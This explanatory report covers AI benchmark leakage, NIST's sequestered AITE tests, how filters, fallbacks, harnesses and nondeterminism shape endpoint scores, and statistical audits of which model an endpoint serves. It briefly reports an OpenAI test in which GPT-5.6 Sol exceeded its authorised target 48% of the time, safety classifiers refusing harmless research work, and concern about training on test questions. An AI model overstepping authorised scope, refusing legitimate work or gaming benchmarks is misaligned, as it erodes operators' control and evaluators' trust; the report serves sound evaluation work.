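ARC Prize has found signs that developers train on its puzzles. In December 2025 it reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its written reasoning on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, had matched digits to the colours they represent, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. The public puzzles use the same code and are enough to explain the result, so it does not show that the semi-private set leaked.

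Secrecy and isolation didn't fully protect the first ARC test either. Organisers used the same private set of 100 puzzles in four competitions from 2020 to 2024, and had reported around 10,000 scores on it by the end of 2024. Contestants never saw the puzzles, but they could use their scores to tell whether a change to their program had helped. ARC Prize gave this as one reason for building a new test.

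### FrontierMath and its funder

A test's owner can also show a developer the questions outside the test itself. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take specialists hours or days. On 20 December, OpenAI said its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch revised its paper the same day to disclose OpenAI's support for the work, which some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about.

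In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions. He said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was preparing a holdout set of about 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Test makers keep back a holdout set so that they can compare scores on it with scores on the rest of the test.

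OpenAI's access gave critics a reason to doubt the o3 result, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, lower than OpenAI had reported. But OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, on an older edition of the problem set, and any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

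Problems that Epoch held back from OpenAI give better evidence about leakage. In 2025 Epoch added a harder tier of 50 problems. It published two, OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28, and Epoch held back the other 20. When Epoch ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on the tier in January 2026, the model solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it did not. Leakage would have made the model do better on the 28, unless the held-back problems were much easier. With so few problems, the comparison could miss a small leak, but it is evidence against a large one.

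To run that check, Epoch had to send the 20 held-back problems to the model on OpenAI's servers. Epoch kept the solutions private, so OpenAI would have had to solve the problems itself before it could train on the answers. If a holdout depends on the developer never having seen the questions, it works properly only once with each developer.

### NIST's own sequestered AI test

In July 2026, NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which appears to go back to the older arrangement. It belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not to CAISI. In its road map of 24 July, NIST (2026) describes a "sequestered testbed environment" in which it tests models on data that their makers have not seen. The evaluation is voluntary, and *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period.

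Organisations can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that others cannot get, along with a useful task to perform on it, and receives measurements of how well leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. For example, a hospital with records it could never publish might be a data provider without having to build its own testing system. NIST relies on the data provider to have kept the dataset private until then.

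The first three tests described in NIST's *AITE Overview* each give a model images and ask for a short text answer. The quantum test is about quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. Researchers now tune these dots largely by trial and error. The genome test is about variants, places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. The public safety test uses still frames from video.

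| Test | What the model has to do | Items | Error score of Example Model 1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Give the probabilities that an image patch shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Genome variants | Decide whether software identified all the listed variants correctly | 10,000 | 0.5606 (0.5492–0.5721) |
| Public safety | Say whether three video frames show evidence of a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.0688 (0.0309–0.104) |

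The scores come from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, and lower is better on each test. By the middle of August, the only entry was "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025 that NIST lists as submitted on 1 May 2026. It did badly on the genome test. If the score is the average of the two error rates, as its name suggests, a program that always gave the same answer would get 0.5, slightly better than the model. The quantum result may be just as poor. If NIST averages the squared error over the three probabilities, a program that always answered one third for each would score about 0.22, provided the experts' labels name a single state. The public safety score depends on how heavily NIST weights missed events against false alarms. NIST cautions against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

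It is less clear how a closed model would enter. The FAQ for NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists as eligible any model that "can adhere to the API" and meets the evaluation criteria. Neither the FAQ nor the road map specifies whether "the API" means functions in a file that the company hands over, as in NIST's fingerprint tests, or a service on the developer's servers.

Other parts of NIST's wording suggest that submitters hand over the model itself. NIST promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for sensitive government information that isn't classified. That promise makes most sense if NIST holds a copy. A sequestered environment would also lose its purpose if a program inside it sent each image to an outside company.

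If a developer hands over its model, NIST can protect the test data as it does in its fingerprint tests, by running the model offline and keeping the output. Developers of small or open-weight models would probably be satisfied with protection at the unclassified level, but developers of closed frontier models probably would not.

If NIST tested a closed model through its API, the developer's retention terms and any extra terms NIST negotiated would protect the test data. Even OpenAI's strictest terms include a rare-case exception for image inputs, which would apply to every item in the first three tests because they all use images. NIST also promises data providers that no model will train on their data. It could enforce that promise on its own machines, but with an API it would have to rely on the developer's promise.

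AITE may still become useful for testing closed models from smaller companies, or versions that a developer is willing to hand over. The road map includes hundreds of tests, full automation and enough security for sensitive government data. NIST also posts results with the submitter's name, as it does in its fingerprint tests. In AITE's first phase, though, NIST will accept only "a very limited number" of additional tests and models.

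### DualChem after its first thirty models

A test from CAISSI's own partnership has a harder secrecy problem. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, released DualChem on 28 October 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark from an agreement that Scale signed with the centre in February 2025. CAISSI and other government experts advised on the benchmark's scope and question categories.

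DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, such as synthesis and purification, that either an honest researcher or someone planning harm could ask. Scale tested more than 30 models on it. The models averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% unaided and 48% with a language model's help. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway.

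Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that the company had made sure no model had ever seen the questions, and that the data is "held out". Both claims can be true of the first run, but any closed model that Scale reached through an API would have received the questions on servers outside Scale's control. The people who used a language model for help may also have typed in parts of the questions.

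Questions about dangerous chemicals face a greater risk of exposure because a developer could keep them longer to prevent harm. Zero retention would reduce the risk where a developer offers it, but it would not be available for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The risk also grows with each developer that receives the questions. If ten developers received them and each had an independent 2% chance of letting them into training data, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%.

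Scale's commercial ties matter for the same reason that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath did. Meta, which bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, makes the kind of models that DualChem is designed to test. This is not evidence that Meta has seen the questions, but a government evaluator would want to know which Scale employees can read them and whether any of those employees also prepare training data for Meta or other customers.

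Scale or CAISI could keep part of DualChem secret by not sending some of the questions to any developer. Scale could send 300 questions now and save the other 300 to check a later model. A much higher score on the old half than on the new one would suggest a leak. Each half would give a less precise score, because the margin of error for a score near 50% grows from about 4 points with 600 questions to nearly 6 with 300. Six groups of 100 would allow six rounds of fresh questions for each developer, with a margin of about 10 points in each round. After that, Scale would need chemists to write new questions, or a way to run closed models on machines that their developers can't read.

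## What answers when an evaluator queries a model endpoint

Even if the test questions stayed secret, an evaluator would have to work out what the score describes. A fingerprint score belongs to a known set of files, but an endpoint's answers come from the served system, which consists of the model's weights and the prompts, filters, routing and tools that the developer has put around them. The developer can change any part of this system between queries, and the evaluator can see only some of the parts.

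### A query's path through the served system

An evaluator's request to a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, starts with the model's name. Some names are aliases, which point to whichever version is newest. In October 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a release, so an evaluator who used one could have tested two versions in the same month without noticing. Other names refer to a snapshot, a version that the developer has frozen. Anthropic dropped the date from its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation, but it promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each undated name still refers to a single snapshot with fixed weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists one snapshot, with the same undated name as the model. The evaluator can choose and record the name, but has no file to compute a checksum from.

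A router then picks a server. Anthropic counts the router, the safety classifiers and the code that selects each token as infrastructure, which it can change without changing the model's name or weights. It warns that such changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. An evaluator can choose between Anthropic's own API and a cloud company's, but can't choose the server.

The model also receives a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message that sets rules for the conversation. Anthropic writes and publishes the system prompt for its chat apps, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* notes. Evaluators who use the API write their own, so the model receives different instructions in the app than through the API. A developer's server could also add text that the evaluator never sees.

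Classifiers may stop a request before the model answers. When Fable 5's classifiers decline a request, the API returns an ordinary successful response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, harmless work can trigger these categories. One category covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, so an evaluator measuring Claude's ability to do AI research might trigger it.

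OpenAI's API also shows safety messages that depend on both the request and the account's recent activity. For GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error to organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests, and usually cuts off their access if they continue for more than seven days. So, unlike a stateless fingerprint library, OpenAI's filters may treat the last of an evaluator's two hundred hacking tasks differently from the first.

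The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's counterpart, maintains a testing program called Inspect. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refused task typically scores zero, just like a task the model tried and failed. Inspect can instead report an error whenever a filter refuses, so the evaluator can count refusals separately.

If the request gets through, it reaches the model itself. CAISI chose to run GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter, but the developer chooses the precision of a closed model. OpenAI's page for Astra gives its context length and prices but not its precision or hardware. The evaluator can set the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works on a problem before answering, to one of five levels from "low" to "max". The evaluator can't set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, or get the probabilities of individual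 tokens. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, both require a reasoning effort of "none", which Astra doesn't support. Without the probabilities, the evaluator can't run some of the statistical tests for whether a model has changed.

Most of the model's reasoning stays hidden. A customer can ask for a summary of Claude's reasoning, but a prompt that tells Claude to write out its reasoning in the answer may trigger a refusal. A filter can also act while the model is still writing its answer, in which case Anthropic tells customers to discard the unfinished text. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs more checks, and its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says the company may not return the content at all. The result can also depend on the product. Before Astra's release, Notebookcheck reported that a flagged task would stop if it came through the API,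 while ChatGPT would ask the user to review the action.

Finally, a model other than the one requested may answer. On Anthropic's own API, the evaluator can switch on a fallback so that Opus 4.8 attempts tasks that Fable 5's classifiers decline. The response names the model that answered. For about an hour afterward, requests in the same conversation may go straight to Opus 4.8. Inspect records these switches, but it gives a warning and ignores the fallback setting when the evaluator reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The same test with the same settings would then produce answers from Opus 4.8 on one platform and refusals on another.

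OpenAI has also switched models with less notice. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company could reroute suspicious requests from users of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the older GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool notified users of the switch.

A score therefore belongs to the whole served system. Let *s* be the share of tasks the model would solve without a filter, *r* the share that the filter declines, and *f* the share of declined tasks that the fallback model solves. If the declined tasks are no harder or easier than the others, then:

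score = s(1 − r) + rf

Suppose the model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, the filter declines 30% of the set, and the fallback model solves 40% of the declined tasks. The score is 60% without the filter, 42% with the filter alone, and 54% with the filter and the fallback, although the weights of the model under test are the same in all three cases.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

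The part of the served system that stores earlier steps can matter even more than the filters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games made by ARC Prize. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Human testers can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the testers.

To play the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model needs a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game and passes its moves back. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score on the semi-private games in September 2026 was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

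Every move takes a new request, so the harness determines what information carries over between moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward and writes them as ordinary text. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's API preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and ARC Prize can't read it. The API also condenses conversations that get too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

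| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is large at every level. It is 36 points at "max" and about 80 at "low". Astra did much better with more reasoning when it used the Standard harness, but with the adapter its score was so close to perfect that the effort level hardly mattered. The 99.9% run also cost about $7,000 less than the 62.7% run.

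ARC Prize also published scores for Astra at an effort of "none", the setting that, according to OpenAI's guide, Astra doesn't support. Neither organisation explains the discrepancy. If OpenAI offered the setting at launch and later removed it, other evaluators can no longer repeat that part of the test.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. Each developer designs its own memory features, so a comparison that used them would measure those features along with the models. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is worse. TNW's correction, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, describes a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch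 coverage.

OpenAI has a reasonable objection to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) showed that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in ChatGPT, so the official harness tested Sol under a handicap it doesn't have in ChatGPT.

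The same interface can therefore handicap one model more than another, for example a model that writes poor notes. NIST avoids much of this problem by letting fingerprint developers organise the memory within its limits. ARC Prize can't do the same with Astra because the memory that OpenAI designed is on OpenAI's servers. ARC Prize now publishes two labelled results: a standard score, which is better for ranking models from different companies, and an adapter score, which is better for judging what customers could do with Astra.

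### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the likeliest token, yet in practice the same question often gets different answers, even when nobody has changed the model.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines tested how often a model gives different answers to the same request. It sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New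 York City". The 992 answers also differed from one another later in the text.

A model endpoint can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. That size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A tiny difference in a total can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

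Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change slowed the model down, and in a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. A developer could offer this as an option, but one that serves millions of customers has a strong reason not to make it the default. An evaluator who queries an endpoint can't require determinism the way NIST does with fingerprint software.

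Random variation between runs usually has a modest effect on a score. Suppose a model always gets 54 of 120 questions right, always gets 54 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 12. The number of right answers has a standard deviation of √(12 × 0.25), or about 1.7 questions (1.4 percentage points), so two runs could easily differ by two or three points. An evaluator can average several runs, but this is expensive for long tasks. Five runs of Astra at the cost of ARC Prize's 62.7% run would total about $130,000.

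### The faults in Claude in 2025

Averaging doesn't help if part of the served system breaks during the test. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished on 18 September |
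| Wrong characters appeared in answers | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September; Opus only until 28 August |
| The software sometimes dropped the likeliest token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; Anthropic withdrew the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault sent short requests to servers set up for very long conversations. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread traffic between servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The second fault could put Thai or Chinese characters into an answer to an English question. The third, in the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's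 chips, could make a prompt that worked on one request fail on the next.

The effect on a test would have depended on when and where the evaluator ran it. If 16% of a test's requests went to the wrong servers and all of them failed, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would have scored 42%. The real effect must have been smaller, because many of the misrouted requests still got usable answers. But the routing was "sticky", meaning a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there, so a long agent task could have run almost entirely on the wrong server. On Amazon's cloud, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never went above 0.18%, so two evaluators testing the model in the same hour, one through Anthropic and one through Amazon, could have got different scores without either making a mistake.

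Anthropic took weeks to find the faults, although it had full access to its own servers. Its evaluations missed them partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the results were too noisy. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. An outside evaluator can't confirm this, but Anthropic's account is detailed enough to support its claim that the faults were accidental. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 in late August would have learned the cause only when Anthropic published its account on 17 September.

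### Updates and retirement

When a developer changes a model's weights, it usually gives the new version a new name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and got noticeably different results on some tasks. They could compare the two because OpenAI still offered both under separate names. OpenAI shut down the March version on 26 March 2026, so nobody can repeat the comparison through the public API. It scheduled the June version to close on 23 October.

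In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI plans to shut down the first GPT-5 snapshot and the public version of o3 on 11 December 2026. Epoch's 10% score for o3 on FrontierMath came from that public version, so other researchers probably won't be able to check the score after that date. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but doesn't promise this to everyone. Anthropic says it will keep Fable 5 available until at least 9 June 2027, a year after its release.

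An evaluator who finds a mistake in a test of a retired closed model can regrade the saved answers but can't collect new ones. If CAISI writes a better hacking test in 2028, it can run the test on GLM-5.2, because it has the model's files, but not on closed models that their developers have retired. CAISI therefore can't use the test to measure how much closed models have improved since 2026 unless someone still has access to the old ones.

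### Two evaluators testing the same model

Developers may also deliberately give evaluators different systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safety classifiers and Mythos 5 without them. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on 7 August 2026 the company added two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for people it has approved to do defensive security work. Two of the model names listed with them end in "latest", which suggests they point to whichever version is current. Some government testers get versions with fewer safeguards through agreements with the developers.

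Filters can reverse a ranking. According to Fortune (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, while Sol refused 59%. If a hacking test triggered refusals at the same rates, and Astra could solve 90% of the tasks and Sol 60%, an evaluator using the public versions would score Astra at about 8% and Sol at about 25%. An evaluator using versions that didn't refuse would score them at 90% and 60%. The first evaluator would have measured how much help an ordinary customer can get from each model, and the second how much each model can do. If both reports just said "GPT-6 Astra", readers would think one of them was wrong.

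Developers' own announcements can also compare versions that customers don't use. At Astra's launch, OpenAI said that in a new test Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI measured Sol "without production safeguards", so an outside evaluator who tested the version customers use might find a lower rate. To let others interpret a score, an evaluator should report the platform, the date, the reasoning effort, the harness, which safeguards were on, and how many refusals and fallbacks occurred. Even then, the evaluator relies on the developer to know which model was behind the name.

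## Checking by queries which model an endpoint serves

An evaluator can check part of what a developer says about the model served under a given name. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference copy known to be genuine, then compares the answers. Because even a genuine model words its answers differently from one request to the next, the evaluator has to collect many answers from each and test whether both sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

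The false-alarm rate of such a test is the probability that it flags an endpoint serving the genuine model, and its power is the probability that it flags one serving something else. A stricter threshold lowers both. Suppose that 10 of 100 endpoints serve a substitute, and that a test has a power of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average it flags 7 of the 10 substitutes and 4.5 of the 90 genuine endpoints, so about two in five of its flags are false alarms.

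### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form and built a test that needs only the text of the answers. In their main version, 25 prompts each ask the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. The evaluator collects about ten answers per prompt from each source, at most 50 tokens long. The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts the positions where they match:

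distance = (average matches between two reference answers) + (average matches between two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average matches between a reference answer and an endpoint answer)

If two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers also match in 12, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9, or 6. If both sources are the same model, these mixed pairs match as often as the others and the distance is close to 0. To find out how large a distance chance can produce, the evaluator can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and compute the distance again, hundreds of times. The test flags the endpoint if the real distance is larger than, say, 95% of the distances from the random splits.

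In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models whose hosts had rounded the weights or added a hidden watermark to the text. It nearly always detected a swap between models from different families, but it detected a swap between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time, because models from the same family produce similar text.

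Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, all selling access to Meta's open-weight Llama models, and the researchers compared them with the weights Meta had published. The test flagged 11 of the 31. At the 1% false-alarm rate they chose, fewer than one would be expected by chance. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every model, and its version of the smallest Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference. Perplexity's answers varied less than the original's, which could be due to a different sampling setting. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed the connection and said they had not shared the work with any of the companies before publication.

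### Ranking each answer among genuine ones

Customers rarely send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest host might notice a test that does. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt only once and take their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

The method uses the reference copy to score each answer. At every position in the answer, the reference copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the method takes the rank of the token that the endpoint wrote. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer made of tokens that the reference copy would probably have chosen gets a low score.

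The evaluator also has the reference copy answer the same prompt 100 times and scores those answers in the same way. The endpoint's answer then gets a rank between 0 and 1:

r = (reference answers with a lower score + u × reference answers with the same score) / 100

Here *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 70 reference answers score lower, 4 tie and *u* is 0.25, the rank is 0.71. If the endpoint is genuine, its answer comes from the same distribution as the 100 reference answers, so it is equally likely to land anywhere among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1.

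To measure how uneven they are, the evaluator sorts the *n* ranks and compares the *i*-th one with (2i − 1)/2n, where it would be if the spread were perfect. The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared differences:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/2n − rᵢ]²

With five prompts and invented ranks, the calculation looks like this:

| Position after sorting | Perfectly even spread | Genuine endpoint | Substitute |
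|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ω² | | 0.021 | 0.654 |

The substitute's ranks cluster near 1 because it often generates tokens to which the reference copy assigns low probability. With five prompts, a genuine endpoint gives a value above about 0.45 only 5% of the time, so the test flags the second endpoint and passes the first. Zhu and colleagues use 100 prompts, which allows the test to detect much smaller differences.

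The test still misses some changes. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that the host sent to a substitute from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 against versions of three open-weight models rounded to half a byte per parameter. It was about 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate, against one-byte versions of Gemma and Mistral. CAISI had to decide on this kind of rounding when it set up GLM-5.2, so an evaluator couldn't rely on the test to detect which version a host was running. A change too small to detect in 100 ordinary answers usually won't move a benchmark score much.

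When Zhu and colleagues tried both methods on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, Gao's test flagged it in every trial and the rank test in 19%. Gao's test flagged it so often because Hugging Face's API dropped the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character one place to the left and disrupted the position-by-position comparison. With the space restored, Gao's test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

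### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

Hosts also choose their own temperature, discourage repetition to different degrees and add system prompts, usually without telling customers. These choices change the text even when the host has not swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) therefore counts an endpoint as honest if its answers fit any one of 16 to 19 acceptable setups. It also looks for a subtler fraud, in which the host sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

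Their method starts by measuring how surprising each answer is to the genuine model, where a token is more surprising the lower its probability. The evaluator runs the genuine weights over the answer, adds up the surprise of its tokens, subtracts the total that the model would expect of its own writing, and divides by the standard deviation:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

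If an answer has a surprise of 58, and the expected value under the model is 40 with a standard deviation of 5, its *z* is 3.6. The evaluator then looks for the temperature between 0.30 and 1.80 at which the *z* scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. This step removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings, because they shift all the answers together. A substitute's answers are unusual individually and remain so at any temperature. The evaluator counts the answers with a *z* above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than the acceptable setups would produce. For short answers from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 in 200. If the host diverts 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and roughly 8 of those must have a *z* above 3 for the endpoint to be flagged.

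Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate on any endpoint was 6.9%. With 200 requests, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. An audit required less than $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes on one GPU.

In the three settings where the test did worse, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model. The test's power was 0.33 and 0.42 on short answers. On long answers from the developer's own platform, its power was zero, and it reached only 0.07 when a quarter of the answers came from the older model. An evaluator who ran this test on long answers could easily miss an old version left running under a new name, which is one of the likelier substitutions.

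Allowing for so many acceptable setups also weakens the older methods. When Mei and colleagues calibrated adapted versions of Gao's and Zhu's tests in the same way, both had zero power against 10% substitution on short answers. But the allowance is necessary, because when the list of acceptable setups left out the repetition settings, the new test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits. The developer appears to penalize repeated words there, so even an official endpoint can differ from the plain model.

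### Closed models sold by resellers

Gao's test needs answers from a reference copy, and the other two tests also need the copy's weights to score the answers. CAISI could use its own copy of GLM-5.2 to check companies that sell access to that model. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, the closest substitute for a reference copy is the developer's own endpoint, and most work on such models accepts that substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that takes its reference answers from official APIs, except for two open-weight families, for which it uses self-hosted copies. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) assumes that a trusted endpoint serves the model faithfully.

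These tests target resellers, companies that pass customers' requests on to a developer's API and can save money by passing them to a cheaper model instead. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The facts it asks about are more obscure than the height of Mount Everest, which every good model can give, but less obscure than the height of a hill that hardly anyone has written about, which no model can give. On some of these facts, a model gives the same answer every time, often a wrong one, while other models give different answers.

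The evaluator prompts the official endpoint for many such facts, most of them numbers, asks about each one again under different settings, and keeps the questions whose answers stay the same. The evaluator then puts these questions to the official endpoint once more and measures how often its answers change. For Claude Opus 4.6, 681 questions remained, and 4.3% of the answers changed in this last check. Because that rate could be low by chance, the method uses a cautious upper estimate, about 6.4% here. The evaluator then uses a binomial test to check whether the reseller's answers differ from the official ones more often than that. If a reseller answered all 681 questions, the test would flag it at around 55 differing answers, or 8%.

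One reseller that Fang and colleagues audited disagreed on 47.9% of the Opus questions and another on 4.3%, the same rate as the official endpoint. The test flagged 7 of the 28 endpoints across six resellers, and 6 of those 7 were advertised as Claude models. It flagged none of the six endpoints advertised as GPT-5.4. In controlled trials with 16 models, the test caught all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper or in the same price class, and never flagged the genuine model. It also raised no false alarms in 30 trials with changed system prompts, temperatures or added documents, while Gao's test raised 29. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of finding the questions.

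In this study, a company other than the developer sometimes ran the official endpoint. Fang and colleagues reached each model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, and fixed the host for each model. For Claude Opus 4.6, the host was Amazon. They had good reason to trust Amazon more than an anonymous reseller, but they still relied on its word about which model it served.

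### The missing reference copy

An outsider who can compare answers only against the official endpoint cannot check whether that endpoint serves the model the company describes. If OpenAI had served a smaller model under the name GPT-6 Astra since the first day, an honest reseller's answers would still match OpenAI's, and OpenAI's answers a month later would match its earlier ones. An evaluator could also compare Anthropic's API with Amazon's version of Claude. A mismatch would show that the two differ, but not which one, if either, is the model that Anthropic describes. A match would be reassuring only to the extent that both companies were unlikely to be running the same wrong model.

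Developers probably do serve the models they describe, since many employees would know about a swap and customers pay for the result. But the evaluator has to rely on the developer's word and reputation, whereas NIST has a file and a checksum for submitted software. A developer has the weights, so it could run Zhu's or Mei's test on its own endpoint and publish the result, but the evaluator would have to trust that too. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), ordinary variation between answers has already led some researchers to look to hardware that can prove which model ran.

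Passing one of these tests is also weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers that uses Gao's test, warns that a pass does not certify that a host is serving the claimed model, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A host could serve the right model for the evaluator's mathematics prompts and a cheaper one for everything else.

### Watching one endpoint for changes

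An evaluator without a reference copy can still save an endpoint's answers and compare them with later ones, which Gao and colleagues suggested as a second use for their test. This can show whether the model stayed the same during the evaluation, but not whether it was the right one to begin with.

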